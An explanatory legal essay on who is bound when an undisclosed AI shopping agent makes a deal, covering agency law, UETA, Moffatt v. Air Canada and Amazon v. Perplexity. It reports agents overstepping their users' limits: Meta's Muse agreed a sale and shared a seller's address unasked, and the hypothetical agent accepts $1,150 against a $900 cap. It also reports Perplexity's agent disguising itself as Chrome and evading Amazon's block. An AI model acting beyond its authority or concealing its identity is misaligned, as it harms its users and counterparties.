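# Who is bound when an AI agent makes a deal without saying it is an AI

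## The parties, the legal terms and the order of the questions

People have long made contracts through other people, such as brokers and employees. The common law of agency, a body of rules that judges in English-speaking countries have built up case by case, determines who is bound by these contracts. People now also make contracts through AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over several steps and act on outside systems for a user. An AI agent can search listings, write to a seller, bargain and pay, and the person at the other end often cannot tell that a program is writing. When such a deal goes wrong, somebody has to work out who is bound by it: the user, the company behind the program, the person on the other side, or nobody.

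### Dana, "Sam" and Lee

Dana wants a used camera lens and tells an AI agent to buy one for at most $900. The program finds a lens listed by Lee, a private seller, and opens a chat with Lee under the name "Sam". It never mentions Dana or discloses that it is software, and Dana gave it no instructions on either point. After some bargaining, Lee writes that the lens can go for $1,150, and the program answers "Deal." Dana learns the price from the chat log that evening, before anyone has paid or shipped anything, and does not want to pay it, but Lee wants the money.

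Dana is the user, and Lee is the counterparty, the person on the other side of the deal. The third party is the provider, the company that supplies or runs the AI agent. Lee has never heard of the provider either.

Purchases by software are now ordinary. OpenAI's assistants, called Dots, browse, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. In December, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, down from an entry price of $100. Meta's rival product, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026). Shopping is Muse's most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, according to a report on a call with analysts, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people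 used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Meta also advertises that Muse can negotiate for its user, as *Meta wants you to trust Muse* (Kantra, 2026) noted at the launch.

These products require human approval for some purchases. American subscribers approve what a Dot buys through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Meta designed Muse to ask for approval of more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized. Muse does not ask every time because people who must approve every small step start approving by reflex, according to Meta executives cited in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). So the program will agree to some deals before any human has read the final terms, and the user will dislike some of them.

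One such deal made the news in September 2026. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting, says that a buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available and Muse immediately said yes. They agreed on a price, and Muse sent him an address. Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", but nobody came down. Usman said he had believed throughout that he was talking to Robb, and Robb said he had known nothing about the messages, the price or the visit.

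Accounts differ on how far Muse departed from its instructions. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Singleton of the Muse team, who said that in earlier reports of this kind Muse had turned out to be following direct instructions and asking permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Robb and Usman later made amends (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*), so the episode leaves open whether Usman had an enforceable contract. Unlike Lee, who has only the name "Sam", Usman had the right name, because the messages came from Robb's own account.

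### What turns a chat into a contract

A contract begins with an offer and an acceptance. Lee's message naming $1,150 is an offer because it proposes definite terms that the other side need only accept. "Deal" appears to be the acceptance. Lawyers once described agreement as a meeting of the minds. On that view, Dana could easily deny that there was a contract, because Dana never had a price above $900 in mind. Courts have moved away from that view. According to H2O's *Lucy v. Zehmer* (2023), an entry in an open casebook for students, courts now look to what each side communicated or let the other see.

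The case that most American law students read on this point is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia enforced a sale that the seller said was a joke. On December 20, 1952, over whiskey in a Virginia restaurant, W. O. Lucy bet the owner, A. H. Zehmer, that he would not take $50,000 for his farm. Zehmer wrote on the back of a guest check that he agreed to sell, rewrote it from "I" to "We" so that his wife could sign too, and got her signature. He later said he was bluffing to make Lucy admit he did not have the money, and that he had whispered this to his wife out of Lucy's hearing. The court doubted that he was joking, given some forty minutes of discussion, the redrafting and a clause about title. It added that the sale would bind him even if he was, because Lucy had good reason to take the paper seriously and did so, arranging the next day for his brother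 to put up half the price.

This is the objective test of assent, under which a person's words and acts mean what a reasonable person in the other side's position would take them to mean, whatever the speaker privately intended. The court's one exception is that the private meaning matters if the other side knows the speaker means something different. If Lee had seen Dana's $900 instruction, for example, Dana's private meaning would affect how the chat is interpreted.

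The objective test suits software in that nobody has to find out whether a program "intended" to buy a lens. A reasonable seller reading the chat would take "Deal" as acceptance at $1,150, as Lee did. But the test does not settle whose word "Deal" was. That question did not arise in Zehmer's case because he wrote on the guest check himself.

### Acting through another person

Agency law exists to fill that gap where one human being speaks for another. Its old maxim is that whoever acts through another acts personally. *From Fidelity to Precarity* (Westbrook, 2024) traces the maxim to Blackstone's *Commentaries* of 1765 and beyond.

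American lawyers usually take the rules of agency from a Restatement. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, writes Restatements to summarize state court decisions in numbered sections. It has produced three on agency, in 1933, 1958 and 2006. No legislature enacted them, so a court may decline to follow a section, and a statute on the same point overrides it. Still, Westbrook describes the third as widely followed, and cites a 2022 article by Shyamkrishna Balganesh which observes that courts in every US jurisdiction routinely rely on Restatements. A section of the 2006 text is therefore strong evidence of what an American court will do with familiar facts, but weaker evidence of what it will do with a program that bargains in fluent chat, because the drafters were summarizing cases about people and companies. England has no counterpart to the Restatements.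 A single treatise, now in its 23rd edition, dominates the field there, according to *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025).

Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent that another person, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty. DeMott and Tan point out that what the agent knows about the matter in hand also generally counts as known to the principal in dealings with outsiders, a consequence that parties tend to overlook.

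"Agent in law" is a safer name for this figure, since the software industry uses "agent" to mean something else. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that the computer scientist's idea of an agent matches the lawyer's in some respects but not others. Calling a program an agent does not determine its legal status.

If Sam were a human friend of Dana's who had agreed to look for a lens, Sam could bind Dana to a purchase in three ways.

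Actual authority is power based on what the principal told the agent. Sam has it if, when acting, Sam reasonably believes from Dana's words or conduct that Dana wants the act done. A friend who has a $900 limit and buys at $850 clearly has actual authority.

An agent has apparent authority when the counterparty reasonably believes the agent is authorized and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. If Dana had once told Lee that Sam handles all of Dana's camera purchases, Lee could rely on that despite any limit Lee didn't know about. In an 1883 Arkansas case that Westbrook recounts, the manager of a butcher's shop agreed to sell hides he had no authority to sell, took the payment and ran. The court made the shop's owner deliver the hides because the owner had held the manager out as someone to trust. An agent's claims about himself are ordinarily not enough. DeMott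 and Tan allow an exception where the principal has made the agent the only point of contact with the other side, though that too is something the principal did.

Ratification occurs when a principal accepts an act that the agent had no authority to do. The law then treats the act as authorized from the start. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, describe this as giving the authority after the fact. If Sam pays $1,000 without authority and Dana approves after learning the price, Dana has ratified the payment.

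The last set of terms describes how much the counterparty knows about the principal. Which term applies affects whether the agent is also a party to the contract. H2O's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) gives the following usual results when Sam is a human with authority to buy.

| Kind of principal | What Lee knows | What Sam might write | Does the contract usually bind Sam too? |
|---|---|---|---|
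| Disclosed | Sam acts for someone, and who it is | "I'm buying this for Dana." | No |
| Unidentified | Sam acts for someone, but not who | "I'm buying this for a friend." | Yes |
| Undisclosed | Nothing; Lee takes Sam for the buyer | "I'll take it." | Yes |

This kind of secrecy is not improper in itself. A land developer may buy plots through an intermediary who does not reveal that they are acting for someone else, so that the neighbors do not raise their prices. The developer is then an undisclosed principal, and the law has long had rules for the resulting contracts.

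### Why hidden software does not fit neatly

Lee's case resembles the last row of the table, because Lee took "Sam" for the buyer and had no idea that Dana existed. But the rules on undisclosed principals assume that a person acts for the principal, and the fact Lee was unaware of may be that there was no such person.

If Sam is human, Lee can hold Sam to the bargain whatever Dana says. H2O explains that the agent is bound because the counterparty thought she was dealing with the agent. If Sam is software, Lee cannot hold it to the bargain because, as Stern and Greenwood note, software is not a legal entity and can neither enter an agreement for itself nor be held responsible for one. The person Lee believed to be the buyer does not exist, and so has no assets for Lee to claim.

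The legal definitions also fit programs poorly. Section 1.01 refers to one person and another person, and actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, which is hard to apply to a program. DeMott, who led the drafting of the 2006 Restatement, and Tan write that the legal definition does not necessarily cover instrumentalities that people outside the law call agents. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, observes that most laws on delegation presume that both sides of the relationship are actors the law recognizes. The two-person definition also leaves out the developer. The same article notes that a developer can use instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favor retailers that share revenue with the developer. Dana gave the order, but the provider may have influenced how the program carried it out, and Stern and Greenwood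 think a court might in some cases treat the provider itself as the customer's legal agent.

The effect of Dana's $900 limit depends largely on whether a court treats the program as an instrument or as something like a legal agent, though neither category was designed for a tool that chooses its own words and price. If the program is only an instrument, like a pen or a telephone, then "Deal" is Dana's own word. Lee could not have known about the limit, so it starts to look like a private reservation, similar to Zehmer's whispered joke. If the program is something like an agent, the limit defines its authority, and a deal at $1,150 exceeds that authority and does not bind Dana unless another rule makes it binding.

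### The questions in order

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary. There is no need to ask how Dana might get out of a contract that never bound Dana, or to seek compensation from the provider for a loss that fell on Lee.

1. Is the software an agent in law, or a tool that Dana used?
2. Does a statute attribute the software's act to Dana? The main American candidate is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*.
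3. What did Lee not know: that "Sam" was software, that Dana stood behind the purchase, or both?
4. Did authority of any kind cover a price of $1,150?
5. If not, did Dana accept the deal afterwards, in words or by conduct?
6. If there is a contract, can Dana or Lee undo it, whether for a mistake or because "Sam" was not a person?
7. Can whoever bears the loss pass it on to the provider?

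## Decide whether the software is an agent in law or a tool

American law treats a program as a tool, not an agent. Only a person can be a principal or an agent, and under section 1.04(5) of the Restatement, "person" covers individuals, government bodies, and any organization or other entity that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. A program can do neither. As Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, the official comment therefore groups programs with animals and inanimate objects as instrumentalities, meaning tools through which someone changes their own legal position.

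This test depends on whether the law lets something own property and owe money, not on how intelligent it is. A company with no staff can be an agent because a statute lets it do both. The program "Sam" bargained well enough that Lee took it for a human buyer, but it can't be an agent because no statute lets it own or owe anything.

DeMott, the Restatement's principal drafter, defended this position in a May 2026 article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. As Mik (2026) summarizes the argument in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, the software is not the common-law agent of either the developer who creates it or the user who deploys it. It cannot give the consent or owe the fiduciary duties that agency requires. An agent in law must also pay for losses it causes, and software has no assets to do so. The argument applies even when the software works for hours without supervision.

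DeMott also warns against borrowing only the convenient parts of agency law. For instance, a court that called the program an agent in order to bind Dana might also have to treat Dana as knowing any information the program had.

### How a tool can make a contract

Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, argue that software can bind the person who uses it even if it cannot be an agent. They rely on what they call the instrumentality principle, under which a person who acts through a tool acts directly. They borrow an example from the Restatement, in which an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a neighborhood store and pays the store afterwards. One day the dog goes without any command. The owner still owes the store for the beer, because the owner bought it using the dog as a tool, not as a representative. The example suggests that something can show some initiative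 and still be a tool.

Courts have long treated machines as tools. In *McCaughn v. American Meter Co.* (1933), a US appeals court found that a coin-operated gas dispenser made sales "without any working human agency". In *Thornton v. Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English court held that a garage owner contracted with a driver when the machine at the entrance issued a ticket. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com* (2004), a Singapore court held that orders for laser printers became contracts when the seller's website confirmed them automatically, though it did not enforce them because the low price was a mistake. These machines applied preset terms and did not bargain, so the cases support the tool rule but did not test it on software that settles its own price.

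The English High Court dealt with more capable software in *Software Solutions Partners v. HMRC* (2007). The company supplied programs through which brokers placed business with insurers, and customs officials ruled that the software could assess and accept risks on the insurers' behalf, according to Taxation's *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007). The dispute was whether the company's services were exempt from value added tax. The judge reasoned that the software could not be the insurers' agent, because only a person with a mind can be an agent in law. The insurers were still parties to the contracts, because they had put the system forward as their way of making them. This is the closest English authority to Dana's case, but it is a tax ruling, and no one involved was trying to get out of an insurance policy.

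### The case for calling the program an agent

Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the fullest case for the other side in a 2009 article and then in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They argue that a principal who gives an agent authority accepts that the agent will make some choices the principal would have made differently. Unlike a gas dispenser, a program that picks a seller and settles a price makes choices of this kind. Chopra and White would therefore let courts treat a program as having authority to contract for its user, even if it is not a person for any other purpose.

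They find support in the law on children. At common law a child acting as a parent's agent can make a contract that binds the parent, even though the child lacks the capacity to make the same contract personally. They argue that if the law lets a child do this, it could let software do it too.

Chopra and White also say that the tool theory has produced inconsistent results. They cite two American cases, one about a coin-operated locker and one about a bank's night deposit box, in which the courts seemed to reason that no legal relationship arose because a machine could not consent. Seng and Tan read the cases differently. They say the locker case depended on whether the locker company or the customer controlled the contents. In the deposit case, the judges treated the customer's bag of money as an offer that the bank still had to accept. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court later held that a night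 deposit could create a debt at once. Seng and Tan's reading is more convincing, because neither result required the machine to be anyone's agent.

A stronger argument for agency, from Chopra and White, is that the user bears the risk of all the program's errors if it is a mere tool. They sort these errors into three kinds and ask who should bear the risk of each in an eBay auction, where a program bids for the user up to a maximum. Seng and Tan reply that such an auction involves at least three programs, serving the seller, the bidder and eBay, and that each party should answer for its own.

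| Kind of error | How it could lead to a price of $1,150 | Who bears the loss in the auction, with the program as an agent (Chopra and White) | Who bears it, with the program as a tool (Seng and Tan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: the program follows a mistaken instruction | Dana types $1,200 instead of $900 | The user | The user |
| Induction: the program generalizes wrongly and makes a contract the user objects to | It infers from earlier purchases that Dana will pay extra for a rare lens | The user or the counterparty at first, with a claim against the operator | The user |
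| Malfunction: the program fails to apply a correct instruction | A fault deletes the limit | The user or the counterparty at first, with a claim against the operator | The operator |

Seng and Tan can assign responsibility for malfunctions to eBay because eBay built and runs every program in the auction. Dana's provider runs only one side of the conversation, and Lee has no dealings with the provider. Seng and Tan's answer therefore helps Dana less than it helps a bidder on eBay.

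Lauren Henry Scholz reached a position similar to Chopra and White's, but argued from consent. In *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), Scholz argued that when a firm uses software whose choices it can neither predict nor explain, nobody at the firm has intended the terms the software picks. Scholz would have courts treat such software as a constructive agent, which is not an agent in fact but counts as one when deciding whether there is a contract. The objective test of assent somewhat weakens this argument, since it disregards private intentions. But Zehmer chose his own words, whereas Dana only started the program, and Lee did not see that happen.

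Powell thinks the analogy with agency gets stronger as software becomes more autonomous. The Restatement's comment describes programs as instrumentalities "at present", and Powell thinks its drafters had only automated systems in mind, which do complex work in settings their designers laid out. Autonomous systems, by contrast, cope with events that nobody anticipated. Powell would recognize them directly as persons because, in Powell's view, personhood depends on the moral recognition of autonomy.

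As a fallback, Powell uses an idea from the law professor Shawn Bayern, who suggested that American statutes on limited liability companies are flexible enough that someone might set up a company, put software in control of it, and leave it with no human members. The company would be a legal person, so it could act as an agent and have its own money. Nobody has set up such a company for "Sam", and Powell concedes that legislatures could amend the statutes to rule such companies out.

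### What an agent in law must be able to do

Anthony Bellia objected in *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001) that agency requires consent from both sides, and that a program cannot consent. The comparison with children has the same problem because, as Seng and Tan point out, a child who acts as an agent must understand enough to agree to the role and to do the act.

A more practical problem arises when an agent exceeds its authority. An agent in law who deals with an outsider warrants, or implicitly promises, that it has authority, and must compensate the outsider if it does not. Seng and Tan ask who would make that promise for a program, and who would pay if it were broken. If the user must pay as the program's owner, the user becomes both principal and agent. If the developer must pay, the developer becomes the agent of everyone who uses its software. A program may also consist of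 several programs working together, which makes it hard to say which one made the promise.

Lawmakers could solve part of this by making programs legal persons that must be registered and insured, as the European Parliament proposed for autonomous robots in 2017. Simon Chesterman argued against such steps in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), saying that existing people and companies can carry the liability and that a new artificial person would let them shift it elsewhere.

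Bayern's writing on contracts suggests that courts can hold a person to a deal without treating the software as an agent. A person can agree in advance to accept whatever a process produces, and ordinary contract law can enforce that commitment. This reasoning fits a trader who joins an automated exchange knowing its rules, but it fits Dana less well, because any advance commitment Dana made was limited to $900 and Dana never expressed it to Lee.

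Part of the defence of the tool rule is now out of date. Seng and Tan (2021) relied on the limits of software at the time, which they said lacked true autonomy and could not take on a wide variety of new tasks. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes programs that take an open-ended goal, make a plan and carry it out with little human involvement. A tool rule that depended on the earlier limits would now be hard to defend. The argument from legal capacity is less affected, because even a program that plans very well has no money of its own to pay Lee.

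Kolt uses agency law for a more modest purpose, to find what can go wrong when people delegate to software. In one example, a user tells a program to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, but doesn't say which methods are off limits, how often it should report back, or whether it may pass work to other programs. Lawyers know these problems from human agents, so their experience helps spot them whether or not the program is an agent in law. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will carry over as easily. Monitoring, for instance, may not work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions people cannot interpret.

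### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Courts have seldom had to choose between these views. A Canadian tribunal came close in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, made the trip, and claimed the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

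The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. He found that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

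Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a human employee. Employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers in the course of the job, and a principal does not escape responsibility merely because its agent is a separate person.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong in which one person carelessly gives false information and another loses money by reasonably relying on it. Rivers did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper fare. Other courts need not follow a small-claims decision, but this one is persuasive on a narrower point, that a business cannot avoid responsibility for its software's statements by treating the software as a separate person.

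The setting also differs from Lee's. Mik uses the case to argue that people who deal with a company's chatbot see one party, the company, and do not think of an agent and a principal. Lee saw one party too, but it was "Sam", who does not exist.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The most important American decision so far arose from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has a built-in Assistant that can browse and buy on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity that the company had tried to conceal the Assistant's activity by misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that it had put up a technical barrier on August 19 of that year and that Perplexity had released an update to get around it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent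 access to marketplace*.

Perplexity publicly accused Amazon of not believing in a customer's right to have "an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", CX Dive reported. That language makes the Assistant sound like an agent in law. In court, however, Perplexity treated it as a tool, arguing that the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by Comet's users, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

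Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute of 1986, and a similar California statute, both of which deal with unauthorized access to computers. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of the store during the case. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, regardless of what users had allowed. Perplexity had argued that a user's agent inherits the user's permissions, and Search Engine Journal read the order as rejecting that argument. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order the following week, so it never took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity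 AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Another judge on the panel, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On August 4, 2026, the panel lifted the injunction. It never had to answer Hinderaker's question, because it decided the case by following the messages between the computers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the path:

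1. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and only the browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for using the page.
4. The Assistant carries out those instructions in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon "with the help of the Assistant", and that Perplexity did not. They also ruled out the Assistant, because the statute applies to "whoever" gains access and they read that word as referring to persons. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

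That sentence helps the tool theory, but the panel was interpreting one word in one statute. It said it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, including in tort. The judges also resolved doubts against liability because the federal act carries criminal penalties, and partly because Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution. Those reasons don't apply to a court deciding whether Dana bought a lens.

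The panel also relied on facts that may not hold for other products. It said the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" of the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions (quoted in the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). An AI agent that runs on the provider's own computers and contacts the store from there would be a different case under the anti-hacking statutes. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman expects courts to examine what providers do for their users, and to treat the provider as the actor once its role passes a threshold that nobody has yet defined.

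How the messages travelled should matter much less in contract law. Lee read words on a screen, and a reasonable seller would understand "Deal" the same way whichever company's computer sent it.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and its case now relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse from its store the evening before, and it complains that Muse also does not identify itself while browsing.

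Under a contract theory, the users are part of the dispute because they agreed to Amazon's conditions. The August ruling expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms for users. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* instead relies on agency, reasoning that a principal is liable for an agent's conduct and that the users may be the more appropriate target. Comet's users had told the Assistant to shop on Amazon, so the tool theory and the agency theory both lead to them. The two theories lead to different results when software does something its user had ruled out.

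### What the choice changes for Dana and Lee

If the program had bought the lens for $850, Dana would owe the money on either theory. At $1,150 the label matters.

If the program is a tool, any lower price "Sam" proposed was Dana's own offer and "Deal" was Dana's own acceptance, despite the unseen $900 limit. To avoid the contract, Dana would need a defence open to any buyer, such as mistake.

If the program is an agent in law, the price exceeds its actual authority, and Dana owes nothing unless the program had apparent authority or Dana ratifies the deal. Dana has told Lee nothing that would easily support apparent authority, and so far Dana is refusing to pay. Lee could at least have sued a human Sam, but here there is no solvent Sam to sue. Treating the program as an agent therefore protects Dana and leaves Lee to look for a claim against a provider Lee has never heard of.

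An American court would probably choose the tool theory. The Restatement, its principal drafter and the older decisions on machines all support that theory, which puts the risk on the person who decided to use the software. But no court in these cases had to enforce a price that software had agreed to against its user's instructions, and Scholz's doubt about consent is hardest to dismiss on those facts. A judge who shares that doubt could still treat the software as a tool and borrow some rules about authority by analogy, which DeMott accepts for apparent authority. In most states, though, the judge would first have to ask whether a statute already makes the program's "Deal" Dana's act.

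## Attribute the deal under electronic transactions statutes

In most American courts, Lee's best starting point is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model law that state legislatures enact, sometimes with changes. It was written with online bookshops and factory ordering systems in mind. Its main purpose is to stop people from escaping a contract merely because it is electronic, and section 7 bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because the parties used electronic records to make it.

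One sentence in the drafters' introductory note to UETA would decide the case for Lee if read alone. It describes the act as making clear that machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a human reviews the particular deal. But in the same note the drafters insisted that UETA is not a general contracting statute, and they left attribution and mistake, among other matters, to existing law. A court therefore has to work through the act's sections to see how much they decide.

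### Whether UETA covers the chat

UETA applies to transactions, meaning dealings between two or more people that relate to business, commercial or governmental affairs. This includes a private sale of a used lens. The drafters' comment on section 2 gives the example of Alice, who sells Bob her car for $2,000 through an internet auction site. The act fully covers their sale even if both are consumers.

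Dana's program fits the definition of an "electronic agent" in section 2(6). The term covers a computer program used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records without review or action by an individual. The word "agent" does not have its agency-law meaning here. Under the official comment, the program is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own.

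The drafters assumed that programs could act only within preset instructions, but they suspected this might change. They cited a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison on software that might learn from experience and write new instructions for itself, and wrote that courts could interpret the definition to take account of such software if it emerged. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out that UETA still makes no provision for a program whose acts might count as the result of its own intent. That gap does not affect the definition much, since a program that chooses its own words still responds to messages without human review. But it does give Dana's lawyer an argument, because the comment bases the user's responsibility on the tool's lack of will. A court that follows the tool theory would answer that Dana chose to use the program, whatever it did afterward.

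The rules on machine-made contracts also require an "automated transaction", which section 2(2) defines as a deal in which no individual reviews the acts or records of at least one party in the ordinary course. In the drafters' example, an automaker's computer sends an order and a human employee of the supplier accepts it. The transaction qualifies even though only one side is automated. Lee is in the employee's position, except that the employee presumably knows a computer placed the order.

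A product's approval settings can take a deal outside this definition. If the program had shown Dana the $1,150 price and Dana had tapped "approve", an individual would have reviewed the acceptance, and no special rule would be needed to attribute it to Dana.

Section 5 also requires each party to have agreed to deal by electronic means, which courts infer from conduct. Lee agreed by posting a listing and bargaining by chat, and Dana agreed by sending a program to shop online. Lee never agreed to deal with a program, but section 5 requires agreement to the medium, not to who or what is writing.

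The best argument for a narrower reading comes from the drafters' example of Joe's business card. Joe hands out a card with an email address, and a recipient may infer that Joe will deal by email about that business but not about other things. By analogy, Lee agreed to chat only with people. The analogy is weak, because the limit in Joe's case is on the subject of the messages, not on who or what sends them. The argument would also be awkward for Dana, who would be relying on Lee's ignorance of something Dana's own program never disclosed. And it might achieve little, because if section 5 is not met, UETA does not apply and other law decides whether there is a contract.

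### Whether "Deal" was Dana's act

Section 9(a) attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person". That test is nearly circular for software, so most of the guidance comes from the comment. According to the comment, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, and the rule attributes the record to the person "operating or programing" the machine rather than to the machine itself.

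Those two words can refer to different people. Dana operated the program, but the provider built it. Proskauer raises a similar problem with the comment on section 14, which derives the intention to contract from the "programing and use" of the machine. That seems to assume the programmer and the user want the same thing, which is doubtful if the provider has a deal with particular retailers. Nothing suggests that Dana's provider had any interest in Lee's lens, so Dana is the obvious candidate here.

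The $900 limit is a greater difficulty. The comment gives three examples of records that section 9 attributes to a person:

- The person types their own name in an emailed purchase order.
- An employee with authority to do so types the person's name.
- The person's computer, programmed to reorder goods when inventory figures fall within set parameters, issues an order bearing the person's name or other identifying information.

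In the examples, the employee has authority and the computer stays within its parameters, so none of them covers a program that exceeds its user's limit. The drafters also wrote that section 9 does not change existing rules on attribution. Dana can therefore argue that the law would not attribute an employee's unauthorized order to the employer without some further basis, and that it should treat an order from a program that exceeded its limit the same way.

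Lee's reading fits the statute's structure more naturally. Section 9(a) covers whose act a record was, and section 9(b) separately covers its effect, given the context and surrounding circumstances. Dana started the program, gave it the task and stood to get the lens, so the messages were Dana's. The limit is then relevant only to their effect, and nothing in the surrounding circumstances revealed it to Lee. However, this reading rests on a comment that legislatures did not enact along with the text.

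In at least one state, Arizona, Lee would not need the comment. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9* keeps the uniform wording, but the Arizona Legislature's *44-7009. Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* attributes a record to a person if it was the act of "the person or the person's electronic agent". The Arizona text does not require the program to have followed its instructions, so an Arizona judge would have less reason to treat the $900 limit as a question of attribution.

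Lee must still prove that the messages from "Sam" are attributable to Dana. Section 9 allows proof in any manner, and the drafters mention passwords, cryptographic keys, past dealings between the parties, and the line a fax machine prints at the top of a page. Lee would probably begin with the marketplace's account records, then look for a delivery address, payment details and the provider's logs. Evidence of a security procedure, such as a login check, could help rebut a claim that a hacker sent the messages, though UETA creates no presumption in favor of such evidence.

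The logs could help both sides. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends that providers keep records of what a program did and why, partly because they can help show that the user authorized it to act. Dana's log would connect Dana to the chat, but it would also show the instruction to spend no more than $900. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) similarly points out that proving a linked account acted does not prove that its owner intended the specific transaction.

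### Older cases on automated dealing

Because section 9 leaves attribution to existing law, court decisions on earlier machines still matter. *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972) is the most useful for Lee. A driver's insurance had lapsed when he struck and killed a pedestrian. He paid the overdue premium afterwards, and State Farm's computer reinstated the policy, backdated to before the accident. A federal appeals court held the company to the reinstatement. The judges reasoned that a computer does what people direct it to do, so the company's own staff had made the mistakes.

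That reasoning only partly fits Dana's case, because State Farm's computer followed its procedure, while Dana's program appears to have ignored an instruction. The result still favors Lee, because State Farm had to honor a commitment that no informed employee would have made.

But an automated reply isn't always an acceptance. In *Corinthian v. Lederle* (1989), a drug distributor learned that a vaccine's price was about to rise sharply and ordered 1,000 vials through the manufacturer's automated telephone system, which issued a tracking number. Lederle then shipped 50 vials at the old price and offered the rest at the new one. The federal trial court held that the distributor had only made an offer and that issuing the tracking number did not accept it. Lederle had reserved the right in its price list to accept orders at its home office. Unlike a tracking number, which a reasonable buyer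 would take as confirmation that an order had arrived, a reply of "Deal" would lead a reasonable seller to believe that the buyer had agreed.

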